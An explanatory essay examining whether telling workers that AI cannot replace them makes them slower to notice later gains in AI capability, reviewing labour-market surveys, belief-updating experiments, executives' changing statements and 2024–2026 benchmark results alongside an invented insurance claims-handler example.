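# How reassurance that AI cannot replace workers affects later vigilance about new AI capabilities

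## How reassurance could affect later vigilance

Since generative AI tools reached ordinary offices in the early 2020s, employers, economists and technology executives have often told workers that the tools are too limited to replace them. Such *reassurance* aims to lower concern by denying that AI can or will replace workers. It may well be true when given, but AI systems keep changing, and people who adopted them believing that AI cannot do their jobs might be slow to notice when it can, or slow to respond. No known study has followed the same workers from hearing the message through a later rise in AI capability, so judging the idea requires examining the evidence for each part of it separately.

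In an invented case, a claims handler at an insurance company hears from her manager in 2024 that AI cannot do her job. He says it can tidy up a letter, but it loses track of what is in a long medical file and makes up policy clauses. She tries it and finds that he is right. Relieved, she starts using it for letters and checks each one. By 2026 the company has twice replaced the model behind the tool, and the new one can work through a whole file, find the contradictions and draft a decision that her supervisor would sign. She still uses it only for letters, and nothing in her work has required her to find out what else it can now do.

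### The suspected chain

For the manager's remark to have made her late, several things must have happened in turn. First, the remark must have lowered her worry, and there is experimental support for this step. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) gave randomly chosen respondents in the United States and Germany scientific information on what automation was likely to do to the labor market. Their concern fell, though the response depended on what they already believed. Information can also raise worry. *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) told workers how automatable their occupations were, and they became more concerned and more willing to train.

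Lower worry must then have eased her into using AI, which is less certain than it sounds. Reich, Wolfe and colleagues surveyed 2,257 employees for *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) and found that having a varied, autonomous job was more consistently associated with adopting AI than any kind of perceived threat was. People who felt that AI was adding to their tasks used it more often. The survey was done at a single point in time, so it cannot show causation, but people clearly can fear AI and still use it. Fortune's *Why are workers resisting AI* (2026) describes a Virginia social worker, Scott Segal, who regularly uses AI to find health care resources for his patients, believes it could soon replace him, and is "planning ahead."

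For reassurance to affect the claims handler's later vigilance, what she learned in 2024 must also have lasted. It would last too long if she stayed too close to her first impression despite later evidence (*anchoring*), or if she changed her mind in the right direction but by less than the evidence warranted (*conservative updating*). *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people worked through grammar, travel-planning and picture-question tasks with a simulated AI. Participants carried their beliefs about its accuracy from one task into the next, and within a task they revised those beliefs at roughly half the rate prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing new evidence. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), by the same researchers, reanalysed the data and found that 67% of the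 reported beliefs did not change at all after feedback, while those that did change moved nearly as far as the formula prescribes. (An unchanged number may hide a small change of mind, or just reflect rounding.) The simulated AI's accuracy on each task stayed the same throughout, so the experiment measured how people learn about a fixed system and did not test how they track a changing one.

Updating an opinion of the AI was also easier in the laboratory than it would be in an office, because participants learned on every trial whether the AI had been right, even when they had declined to use it. At work nobody supplies that feedback. If the claims handler never gives the tool a medical file, she gets no evidence about how it handles them and keeps the opinion she formed in 2024. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes a habit that would make this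 worse. People tend to decide flatly that a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can or cannot do something. Once she has decided that the tool cannot do a task, she has no reason to try it again.

Testing less in this way would be a form of *complacency*, which means monitoring less than the actual risk warrants because one feels safe. The term comes from research on pilots and other operators who stop watching an automated system for failures. Applying it to a worker who stops testing for new abilities is natural, but it stretches the term. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) also point out in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that other work can draw people's attention away from automation even when they distrust it. A busy claims handler might stop experimenting whether or not anyone had reassured her.

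A reassured worker could then be late to notice a *capability jump*, a rise in what AI can do that is larger or earlier than the previous trend implied. Even people who look for one can miss it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, observed in April that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a much older and weaker model, which gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. Someone who tests AI by asking voice mode a hard question is therefore testing an old system, and the answer may confirm an outdated belief. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in remarks reported in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, contrasted people who had formed their opinion on free, outdated models with people who used the latest ones for professional work and saw massive progress. In the Bentley-Gallup survey (Gallup, 2026), help with homework was the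 only area where more Americans than before said that AI outperforms people, and that share rose only from 26% to 29%. Americans had also become less favorable toward AI in general that year, so some of those answers may express dislike more than ignorance.

Months without layoffs can strengthen the belief further. *Normalization of deviance* happens when an organization comes to accept a departure from its safety standards because no disaster has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase to describe the Challenger space shuttle case. *Out of this world* recounts that engineers knew the shuttle's O-ring seals were eroding and came to accept the erosion because nothing bad had happened yet. The term would apply to the insurer only if it had a standard to depart from, such as a quarterly retest of the tool that the claims department skips once and then every time. A *near miss*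 is an event that could have ended in serious harm but by chance did not. The insurer would have had a near miss if it had planned to halve the claims department and dropped the plan only because a large client happened to renew, but an ordinary year without layoffs doesn't count. In research by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin that Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who read near misses as disasters that did not occur then underestimated the danger and made riskier decisions.

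### Kinds of reassurance

"AI cannot do your job" is a *capability claim*, a statement about what AI can do. Workers also hear three similar kinds of statement. A *deployment claim* is about what has happened or will happen at work, such as "few jobs have been lost." An employer's promise is about one company's intentions, such as "nobody here will lose pay or position because of AI." The third, softer statement is that AI will change a job but not take it. For example, a respondent quoted by INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research, called AI "more of a transformation than a direct replacement."

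Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. In the invented case, only the capability claim is false. The 2026 model can draft the decision, but the insurer has laid nobody off, the claims handler's job has changed a little, and few claims handlers anywhere have lost their jobs. This makes it harder for the claims handler to stay vigilant, because every payday seems to confirm a statement that is no longer true.

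A deployment claim can fail even when AI still cannot do the work, because executives can cut staff based on what they expect AI to do. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) names Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Verizon among the firms that have cited AI as a reason for large layoffs since 2025. Even then, the claims handler's own employer may keep its promise. That promise can also fail on its own, for example if a new owner who never made it keeps her on but moves her to a lower grade.

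When the "change, not take" formula fails, the failure is harder to notice. The formula depends on *occupational exposure*, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can perform or substantially speed up. Suppose that share is high but below 100% for an insurer's claims handlers, so that four people with AI can handle the claims that used to need ten, and the insurer does not replace people who retire. Most of the posts disappear, even though AI still cannot do any one handler's whole job, nobody has lost pay or position, and one company barely affects national figures.

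So evidence about one kind of message does not carry over to the others. The message Arntz and colleagues gave respondents was closest to a deployment claim. Their results do not show whether a capability claim would calm people as much, or whether people would stay calm after the claim stopped being accurate.

### Error vigilance and capability vigilance

The claims handler who reads every letter before it goes out has *error vigilance*, which means she checks AI output for mistakes. She lacks *capability vigilance*, or watching for tasks that AI can do now but could not do before. A single belief might strengthen the first and weaken the second. If she thinks the tool is error-prone, she has good reason to check its letters and no obvious reason to try giving it a medical file.

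Merritt and colleagues discuss all-or-none beliefs about automation, which would strengthen the effect. Researchers measure these beliefs with statements such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken." In earlier research, people who held them lost more trust after an automation error. Catching one made-up policy clause would be enough for someone with these beliefs to dismiss the tool for any task harder than writing a letter.

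But workers also learn about a model by checking its work. A worker who used to correct ten letters a week and now corrects one has seen the model improve, and might wonder what else it can do. Perhaps vigilance about errors and vigilance about new capabilities rise together for tasks that people already hand over to AI, but diverge for tasks that they keep. Nobody seems to have measured both in the same workers, so the idea that one rises as the other falls is a conjecture. It is still relevant to common advice, such as INFORMS's recommendation that organizations ease fears of replacement through open communication and teach employees about AI's capabilities and limitations. A list of limitations should help people catch errors, but somebody has to keep revising it as it goes out of date.

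### Rival accounts

Using AI may be the best way to find out what it can do. In *Substance or Spectacle*, Ford (2026) tested this explanation against the possibility that users focus on the technology's limits to comfort themselves. Ford used a Pew survey from December 2022 and looked at workers who expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally. After adjustment for age, industry and other traits, about 59% of the heavy AI users in this group expected a major impact on themselves, compared with 49% of the light users. If users were comforting themselves, the heavy users should have been less likely to expect this. ChatGPT was only weeks old at the time, but Hartley and colleagues found a similar pattern in surveys running to March 2026, where each extra ten hours of weekly use was associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the chance of losing one's job to AI.

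Neither result is conclusive, because workers who feel exposed may use AI more for that reason, and fearing for one's job is not the same as knowing what the latest model can do. Still, this account challenges the chain, because reassurance could itself increase vigilance. If reassurance leads people to adopt AI, and they learn from using it, then the manager's remark could lead the claims handler to notice the jump in capability sooner than a colleague whom fear kept away from the tool.

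Alternatively, the reassurance about jobs may have been accurate. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in the more exposed occupations, although they acknowledge other papers that report harm to young and entry-level workers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work in which postings for exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that rising interest rates explain the decline better than language models do. If so, a worker who did not fear for her job judged the evidence correctly, and calling her complacent would be unfair. But this evidence only supports claims about the effects of AI's deployment. She may still not know what AI can do, although this has done her little harm so far.

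Warnings might also reduce vigilance more than reassurance does. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the "cry wolf" phenomenon, in which operators who experience many false alarms trust the alarm less and respond to it more slowly or not at all. Workers who have seen several forecasts of mass unemployment fail might respond the same way to news of a real jump in AI capabilities. The evidence on alarms is mixed. In the driving experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable warning cues, and some earlier simulator studies found similar compliance at quite different false-alarm rates.

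Medical research covers nearly the whole path from reassurance to reduced vigilance and delayed action. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015) reviewed 19 studies of patients who had been given an all-clear after doctors investigated possible cancer symptoms. Some patients later assumed new symptoms were benign and delayed seeking help, sometimes years later. Others stayed away because a doctor had once dismissed them and they were afraid of seeming hypochondriacal. The effect of reassurance is hard to separate from that of a failed alarm in this research, because an all-clear after a scare is both. Most of the studies were also small interview studies that relied on patients' recollections.

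### What an ideal test would measure

An experiment could separate these accounts. Researchers would first list the tasks in each worker's job and test which of them the current AI model can do. They would then randomly assign workers to hear a capability claim, a deployment claim, an employer's promise, the "change, not take" formula, a warning, or a neutral message. Random assignment matters because workers who seek out or believe reassurance probably differ from those who do not.

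Every few weeks, the researchers would record each worker's worry, hours of use and beliefs about each task. They would also count how many planted errors she caught and how often she tried the AI on tasks she had marked as beyond it. Workers would then receive a real upgrade to the model, with some offices getting it earlier than others so that the researchers could separate its effect from changes over time. No announcement would tell workers what the model could newly do. The researchers would rerun the task list to see which tasks had become feasible, then count the days until each worker found one. They would separately count the days until she acted on it, such as by signing up for training, because a worker may notice a new capability without saying or doing anything about it.

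If reassurance reduces vigilance as suspected, the group that heard the capability claim should test less and find the new tasks later than the neutral group. If workers learn more by using AI than by watching for new capabilities, that group may find the tasks earlier. If failed warnings are what reduce vigilance, workers who heard a warning that did not come true should be the slowest to find them.

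Questionnaires alone would not be enough to measure later vigilance, because people may change how they rate an AI without changing how much they follow its advice. In the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants who received information about an AI's accuracy later rated it 5.8 points more accurate after one type of recommendation, but they moved toward its advice about as much as the other participants did.

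Existing research covers parts of such a test. *Making Workers AI Ready* (Giuntella et al., 2026) describes a registered trial that gives workers positive information about AI's capabilities and measures whether they adopt AI, which roughly covers the effect of a reassuring message. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) covers the effect of an upgrade, citing research in which a model update disrupted users' understanding of a system and sharply lowered the joint performance of people and machine until the users adjusted. The effect of reassurance on what happens after an upgrade still has to be inferred from studies that each cover one step.

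## The claim that AI cannot replace workers, and its record

In 2024, some experts were saying that AI could not replace workers. Around that time, Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, opened an article with the words "Workers can stop worrying about being replaced by generative artificial intelligence." The article summarized a Wall Street Journal essay by three Wharton researchers, Valery Yakubovich, Peter Cappelli and Prasanna Tambe. The essay probably dates from May 2024, based on an image label in Analytics at Wharton's *AI May Not Be a Job Killer, After All*, which announced it. It had appeared by August 7, 2024, when Fair Observer republished the magazine's article as *AI Can’t Replace You at Work. Here’s Why* (2024).

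### The experts' changing grounds

The researchers' case rested partly on what AI could do. They thought language models were good mainly at summarizing text and producing output from prompts. Yakubovich added that the models could not parse large amounts of data accurately and were a long way from working autonomously and predictably. The researchers also objected that bold forecasts assume firms are bound to use AI for whatever it could do in theory, and Yakubovich expected companies to avoid the risk and move slowly. An extract in the Mack Institute's *Mack Executive Director Valery Yakubovich and Co-Authors in Wall Street Journal* adds that the tools would be expensive, that firms that paid for them would need new staff to manage data and judge the output, and that AI would therefore create more jobs than it eliminated.

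Yakubovich said he was talking about what businesses needed at the time, and he called the picture 40 or 50 years ahead "wide-open." Qualifications like this one were often lost when the claim was repeated. The magazine reported the researchers' view that replacement would not happen "as drastically as many predict," but Fair Observer's headline turned it into an unqualified claim about what AI can do, addressed to the reader. Knowledge at Wharton's site still carried the article in November 2026, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI replace humans?* repeats its main points in the present tense.

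By January 2026, Cappelli was defending much the same conclusion on different grounds. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he described a case study of Ricoh, a digital services company that had used language models to handle insurance claims. The models could do the job "pretty well," he said, but at first they cost three times as much as the employees. A team of six, half of them outside consultants, worked on the project for a year, and Ricoh then paid about $200,000 a month in AI fees. Headcount fell only from 44 to 39. Ricoh's Ashok Shenoy disputed the negative part of this account, saying that the project had broken even in less than a year and had cut total costs by an estimated 15%. He also said Ricoh expected AI agents to automate some workflows partly or fully within another six to twelve months.

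In 2024 the models were not reliable enough to read the data, and by 2026 they could process the claims but cost too much. Cappelli also expected the Ricoh division to become three times as productive, which means about 15 people could handle the old volume of claims that once took 44. The jobs survived because volumes grew, as Shenoy noted, and that growth depends more on Ricoh's customers than on any limit of the AI.

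Cappelli's own article the next month, *Something big is happening in AI, but panic is the wrong reaction* (Cappelli, 2026), argued mostly from how AI had been deployed. He wrote that by 2025 it was hard to find cases where language models had taken over many jobs, and that firms had made some supposedly AI-related layoffs in anticipation of what AI might do. He pointed out that programmers spend as much as 70% of their time on work other than programming, and that if AI writes the reports that take up a fifth of a school principal's week, the school still needs a principal. His one capability claim was that a typical job has many complicated tasks that nobody can automate, "or at least not yet."

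He also listed failed predictions, from the household robots at the 1964 World's Fair to the claim that truck drivers would be obsolete by 2019. These failures are a fair reason to distrust forecasts, but the list includes no test of any current model, so it would sound just as convincing if one could do the reader's job.

Later in 2026, the softer claim that AI would change jobs rather than take them was common. Cappelli was the guest on Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Changing Jobs, Not Eliminating Them* (2026) in September, and in November Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* described AI as poised to take over many tasks within jobs, "but perhaps not the jobs themselves." Fortune (2024) is an earlier example. It reported that the customer-service company Alorica was still hiring aggressively even though its translation tool let a Spanish-speaking employee help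 a caller who spoke only Cantonese. The coverage in both years accepted that AI could do a substantial part of the work.

### Technology leaders change their message

Some AI executives were making alarming predictions while the Wharton researchers were reassuring workers. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, which makes Claude, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs. In January 2026 he was still predicting that software engineers would be obsolete in six to twelve months, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said in February that AI would fully automate the tasks of white-collar workers such as lawyers and accountants within 12 to 18 months.

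The tone then changed within a few weeks. The Wall Street Journal's *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the CEO of OpenAI, saying in late May that the industry had been "roughly right on technological predictions" but "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications." Amodei now suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do the other 10%, which would expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Suleyman said in June he expected AI to help white-collar workers complete tasks, not replace their roles. *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes the phrase "complete nonsense" from Huang, who runs the chipmaker and had never joined the warnings.

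Altman withdrew his claim about how AI would be deployed but kept his claim about what it can do. Amodei, in his reassurance, even assumes that AI can do nearly all of the job. A worker who sees only the headline that AI's makers have admitted they were wrong could easily conclude that the technology fell short of the makers' expectations, which is nearly the opposite of what Altman said.

They also did not withdraw the warnings completely. Altman said the risk to jobs "still may" materialize, and Amodei wrote in a June essay that lasting job loss remained possible. Suleyman's timeline of 12 to 18 months does not end until 2027.

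PYMNTS's *Tech CEOs Walk Back Dire AI Job Loss Predictions* quotes two explanations for the change from David Autor, an economist at MIT. The leaders may have noticed that the labor market was not collapsing as fast as they had expected, or they may have realized that it was bad business to say that a great new product would destroy the economy. Both explanations have some support. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to go public, and also cited a Yale Budget Lab finding that the mix of occupations had not changed significantly since ChatGPT appeared.

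The leaders' own companies were cutting staff at the time. A Chinese account of the Journal's report, 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), reports both Mark Zuckerberg's remark that there should "in theory" be more jobs in future and the 8,000 layoffs that Meta had begun in May. Amazon's Andy Jassy spoke optimistically about job creation in February, a year after announcing that AI would shrink the company's workforce. Amazon then said that its 16,000 job cuts had nothing to do with using AI. An employee could not have learned from these statements whether AI could do her work.

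The share of CEOs in other industries who expected AI investments to reduce headcount also fell, from 46% in January 2025 to 24% that December and 20% by May 2026, according to the consulting firm EY (2026). PYMNTS describes these CEOs as expecting "major job losses," but EY's wording covers any reduction. EY's Andrea Guerzoni concluded, in Brightmine's *Fewer CEOs believe AI will reduce hiring*, that CEOs "do not currently see AI as a substitute for human labour." That sounds like a claim about what AI can do, which a survey of staffing expectations cannot support.

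Such surveys are not very good at predicting deployment either. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce headcount at their organizations within a year. A year later, 14% reported a reduction and 39% expected one in the next year. Results also depend heavily on the question asked. International Business Times covered KPMG's October 2026 survey of 400 American CEOs under the headline *Nearly 9 In 10 CEOs Expect To Hire More Workers Despite AI* (2026), while Lichtenberg (2026), in *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K*, reported that 53% were planning reductions in some areas. The same company can plan both. In EY's autumn survey, four in five CEOs worldwide expected AI to affect roles more than workforce size over the next three years. Yet Human Resources Director's *AI will drive growth at lower headcount, CEOs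 believe* (2026) reports that 46% of the CEOs of large Canadian companies thought many firms would reach their long-term growth targets with fewer people.

### The "rising tide" study

In April 2026, Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* reported that AI would change how people work but was "not going to replace them en masse," according to new research from MIT. The study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), in fact measured how well language models could do work tasks. The researchers took tasks from the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations and kept those where a language model seemed likely to cut the time needed by at least 10%. They wrote one or two text examples of each task and had five of 41 models attempt each example. People with experience of the work scored the answers from 1 to 9, with 7 or more meaning that a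 manager could use the answer without editing.

The July revision of the paper draws on more than 60,000 such evaluations. It found that, in the second quarter of 2024, the best models passed about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they passed more than 70%. If progress continued at that pace, they would pass 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length. Mertens and colleagues regard this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. Axios reported lower figures from the April version, with success rising from roughly 50% to 65% and projected to reach 80% to 95% by 2029.

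The title refers to the shape of progress. Mertens and colleagues modelled the chance of success as

Pr(success) = Λ(α + β log₁₀ T),

where T is the time the task takes a person, Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β shows how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. They estimated β at −0.27. Starting from a 60% success rate, a task ten times as long then has a success rate of about 53%. For the research and software tasks used by METR, an organization that tests AI models, they obtained −1.08, which would bring 60% down to about 34%. A steep curve means that models nearly always fail beyond a certain length of task, and a somewhat better model suddenly brings a whole band of work within reach. That is the "crashing wave." With a flat curve, every new model does a little better on everything.

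Mertens and colleagues argue that a rising tide makes workers less likely to be taken by surprise. This is plausible for a whole economy that researchers are measuring, but less obvious for one claims handler. On their figures, the success rate rises by eight to ten percentage points a year. If she gave the tool ten comparable files each year, she could expect about six usable drafts the first year and seven the next, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. Her real files would also be messier than the study's tasks, which came with all the necessary information and allowed answers of no more than 700 words.

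None of this implies that firms will keep their workers. The paper says it documents "AI capabilities rather than actual AI adoption," and it warns of substantial effects on the labor market if adoption becomes widespread. It also discusses costs and other obstacles that could slow adoption, so Axios had some basis for its summary. But the study's main finding was that AI was quickly getting better at the work Axios readers do, and most of them would have come away reassured.

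### What AI can do now

Marcus made the clearest capability claim of 2026, and it can be checked against later results. In *9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)* (April 1, 2026), Marcus cited the Remote Labor Index as evidence that AI agents, which carry out multistep work on their own, could adequately complete less than 4.5% of jobs done entirely online. The index measures how often agents' work on real paid freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025).

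On November 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. Marcus had written that the situation would probably change someday, most likely only after more radical advances that "could be a decade or more away." In a little over seven months, the top score had reached nine times the number he relied on. The best model still fell short on nearly six projects in ten, however, and his broader point that AI can seldom replace a person entirely is easier to defend than his number.

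The index's rise also looks more like a sudden surge than the gradual increase Mertens and colleagues found. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the index uses whole projects, while Mertens and colleagues used short written tasks and their data end in the third quarter of 2025.

METR has measured similarly fast progress on other work. Its "time horizon" is how long a task would take a skilled human if a model can complete it with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 that was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The tasks are largely software tasks, though, and an insurer could not use a tool that got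 half its decisions wrong. Mertens and colleagues calculated an even faster doubling time of 2.7 months but prefer not to rely on it, because when success rates barely fall as tasks get longer, a tiny improvement in success can appear as an enormous gain in task length.

A capability jump is progress ahead of the trend, so fast progress that stays on trend does not count. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked for a jump in Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Its review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Someone who had followed the field closely and extended the trend with care would have expected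 that level of exploitation in about November 2026. A worker whose opinion of AI dated from 2024 would have been much further off, though few office workers would have had any reason to notice a jump in such a specialized skill.

Some claims that AI lacks the capability to do a job still hold. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Research at Epoch is demanding and not much like claims processing, but the result shows that a model can do very well on benchmarks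 and still be unable to take over a particular job.

### What has happened to jobs

Employment has changed far less than AI capabilities, and the changes researchers have found are concentrated among young people. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

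Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider cause. Canada may also be earlier in adopting AI. The government's national AI strategy, released in June, found that less than 15% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services, according to Human Resources Director.

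Other figures are reassuring but hard to interpret. The payments company Ramp and the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs found that employment grew about 10% more at the companies investing most heavily in AI than at similar companies that had not adopted it. Growing companies have more money to spend on AI, so the investment need not have caused the hiring. Technology companies had announced more than 115,000 layoffs by late May 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Some of them blamed AI, but a company that hired too many people a few years earlier has an obvious reason to do so. Hartley and colleagues also found no clear effect of AI on layoffs in exposed occupations generally, which makes that explanation harder to accept at face value.

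A fall in hiring is less visible from inside a company than a layoff. If the insurer stopped taking on trainees, an experienced claims handler would lose no colleagues and might not notice for a year or two.

### Which forms of the claim have aged badly

Claims that name a specific limit on what AI can do have the worst record. Yakubovich's statement that models cannot parse data was accurate for the systems of 2024, but within two years Cappelli was describing models that could process insurance claims well. Marcus's figure held for only months. Such claims are useful when they are new, because people learn from them what to check, but they need to be dated and tested again with each new model.

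A narrower claim about capability was still true as of November 2026. The best models could not meet a demanding employer's standard across a skilled job, and they failed most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Scores on the index have risen quickly, so this claim may not be reliable for long.

The claim about deployment, that few jobs would disappear, has held up so far for workers as a whole. Yakubovich was right that companies would move slowly, and technology leaders' early timetables for effects on employment look too short, even where they were right about the technology. But "stop worrying" was poor advice for people seeking a first job in an occupation exposed to AI, although economists still disagree about how much of their difficulty AI has caused.

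The claim that "AI will change jobs, not take them" has also survived, partly because it is so hard to contradict. At Ricoh it remained true while AI took over much of the processing and five jobs disappeared, and it would remain true if five more did. Cappelli's conclusion in 2026 was similarly close to his 2024 conclusion, although the Ricoh case had by then removed one of the main arguments for it. A worker who remembered only the conclusion would have had no reason to think anything had changed.

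## What reassurance does to worry and to AI adoption

Most American workers do not expect to lose their jobs to AI, but more of them worry about it than before. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked a national panel of about 1,300 heads of household about AI in December 2024 and again in December 2025. The bank's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of workers worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10%. Worry grew in nearly every industry, age group and level of education. Among respondents with doctorates, the share who were worried rose from zero to 14%, though a panel of this size includes few of them.

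Even in 2024, when workers' worry about jobs was low, about 21% of respondents to the first round of the survey expected AI to make their financial situation worse within one to five years, according to the Boston Fed's *Shaping the Future of Work*.

The rise in worry does not show that reassurance fails to calm people. Workers heard many warnings in 2025, including Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs, and the technology leaders did not soften their message until May 2026, five months after the second round. The briefs also do not link anyone's worry to the messages that person had heard. The nine in ten who were not worried may have found the experts convincing, or may never have thought much about the matter.

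Workers were far more worried about their industries than about their own jobs. In 2025, 60% expected AI to cause layoffs or shrink the workforce in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transportation, 65% expected this, but only 3% were worried about their own jobs. These beliefs can be consistent, because if an industry cuts one job in ten, nine workers in ten keep theirs. But a message that calms people about their industry may not reduce their worry about their own jobs, which is already low for most workers.

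### What a reassuring message changes

The best experimental evidence that reassurance lowers worry comes from a survey Arntz and colleagues ran in February and March 2019, before ChatGPT was released. The 5,147 respondents were aged 18 to 55 and were working or looking for work. Some, chosen at random, read that the latest digital technologies do "not necessarily lead to a decline in employment," because they can make a firm more competitive and so lead it to hire. The text cited a study of robots in 17 countries that had found no drop in hours worked. Another group read a different finding from the same study, that skilled workers had displaced less skilled ones. A control group read neither text.

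The employment message lowered concern about rising unemployment by about 0.15 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, this would move someone from the middle of the control group to roughly its 44th percentile. Arntz and colleagues call the effect small but not negligible, and compare it to the difference in concern between Americans who trust their government and those who do not. Concern that machines would replace people fell by a similar amount. The message about skilled workers had little effect, probably because most respondents already believed it.

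People's worry about their own jobs fell slightly, but by so little that chance could explain it. In the control group, more than half of respondents expected automation to raise unemployment and a little over a quarter were worried about losing their own job within five years, yet the correlation between the two concerns was below 0.1. People apparently learn very little about their own prospects from hearing that the economy will be fine.

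This is a problem for the suspected chain, at least where the reassurance is a deployment claim about the whole economy. The claims handler's reassurance was more personal. Her manager knew her work and told her that AI could not do it, which might have calmed her more than a paragraph about robots would have. Lergetporer and colleagues gave workers alarming information about their own occupations, and it raised their concern. It is a reasonable guess that equally specific reassurance would lower concern as much.

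The message's effect also depended on people's prior beliefs. Before the experiment, respondents said whether they expected technological progress to raise the value of human work, lower it or leave it about the same. Those who expected it to fall or stay the same became less concerned about unemployment. Those who expected it to rise did not, presumably because the message only confirmed their view, but they came to see digitalization as more desirable and worried less about skilled workers. They also wanted less government support for workers, while people who expected no change wanted somewhat more.

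Arntz and colleagues found that reassurance did not, on average, significantly change whether people would retrain, switch occupations or accept lower pay if they lost their jobs. This is only mild evidence against the suspicion that reassurance makes people passive, because the message had not made people feel much safer about their own jobs, so they had little new reason to stop preparing.

Worry does not always lead people to prepare, either. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* describes a second brief, based on the same data, which found that workers afraid of losing their jobs were more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings. The researchers had thought these workers might save more as a precaution. They point out that the workers may already have been short of money, so the finding does not show that worry discourages saving. But it is a reason to doubt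 that a worker who stays worried will also stay prepared.

Nobody knows how long the calming effect lasts. Arntz and colleagues contacted their American participants again after four weeks, and 2,225 responded. Those who had read the employment message had not returned to their earlier level of concern, but the control group's views seem to have changed in the meantime, so the comparison is inconclusive. Four weeks is also much shorter than the two years between the manager's remark and the claims handler's new model.

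### Does feeling safe lead people to adopt AI?

Some argue that reassurance drives adoption: people who fear that AI will replace them avoid it, so removing that fear should make them use it more. INFORMS's advice to ease fears of replacement rests on this idea. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, likewise suggests that highly educated American workers may need "extra reassurance" that AI is meant to support them.

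The Boston Fed's survey gives the argument little support. The researchers estimated how likely workers with some exposure to AI were to fear for their jobs, adjusting for income, industry, age and other traits. Workers who strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive had a 6.1% chance of being worried, and those who strongly disagreed had a 6.4% chance. Workers whose answers fell in the middle were the most likely to be worried, at 21.2%, and they tended to be using AI for some tasks without getting much out of it.

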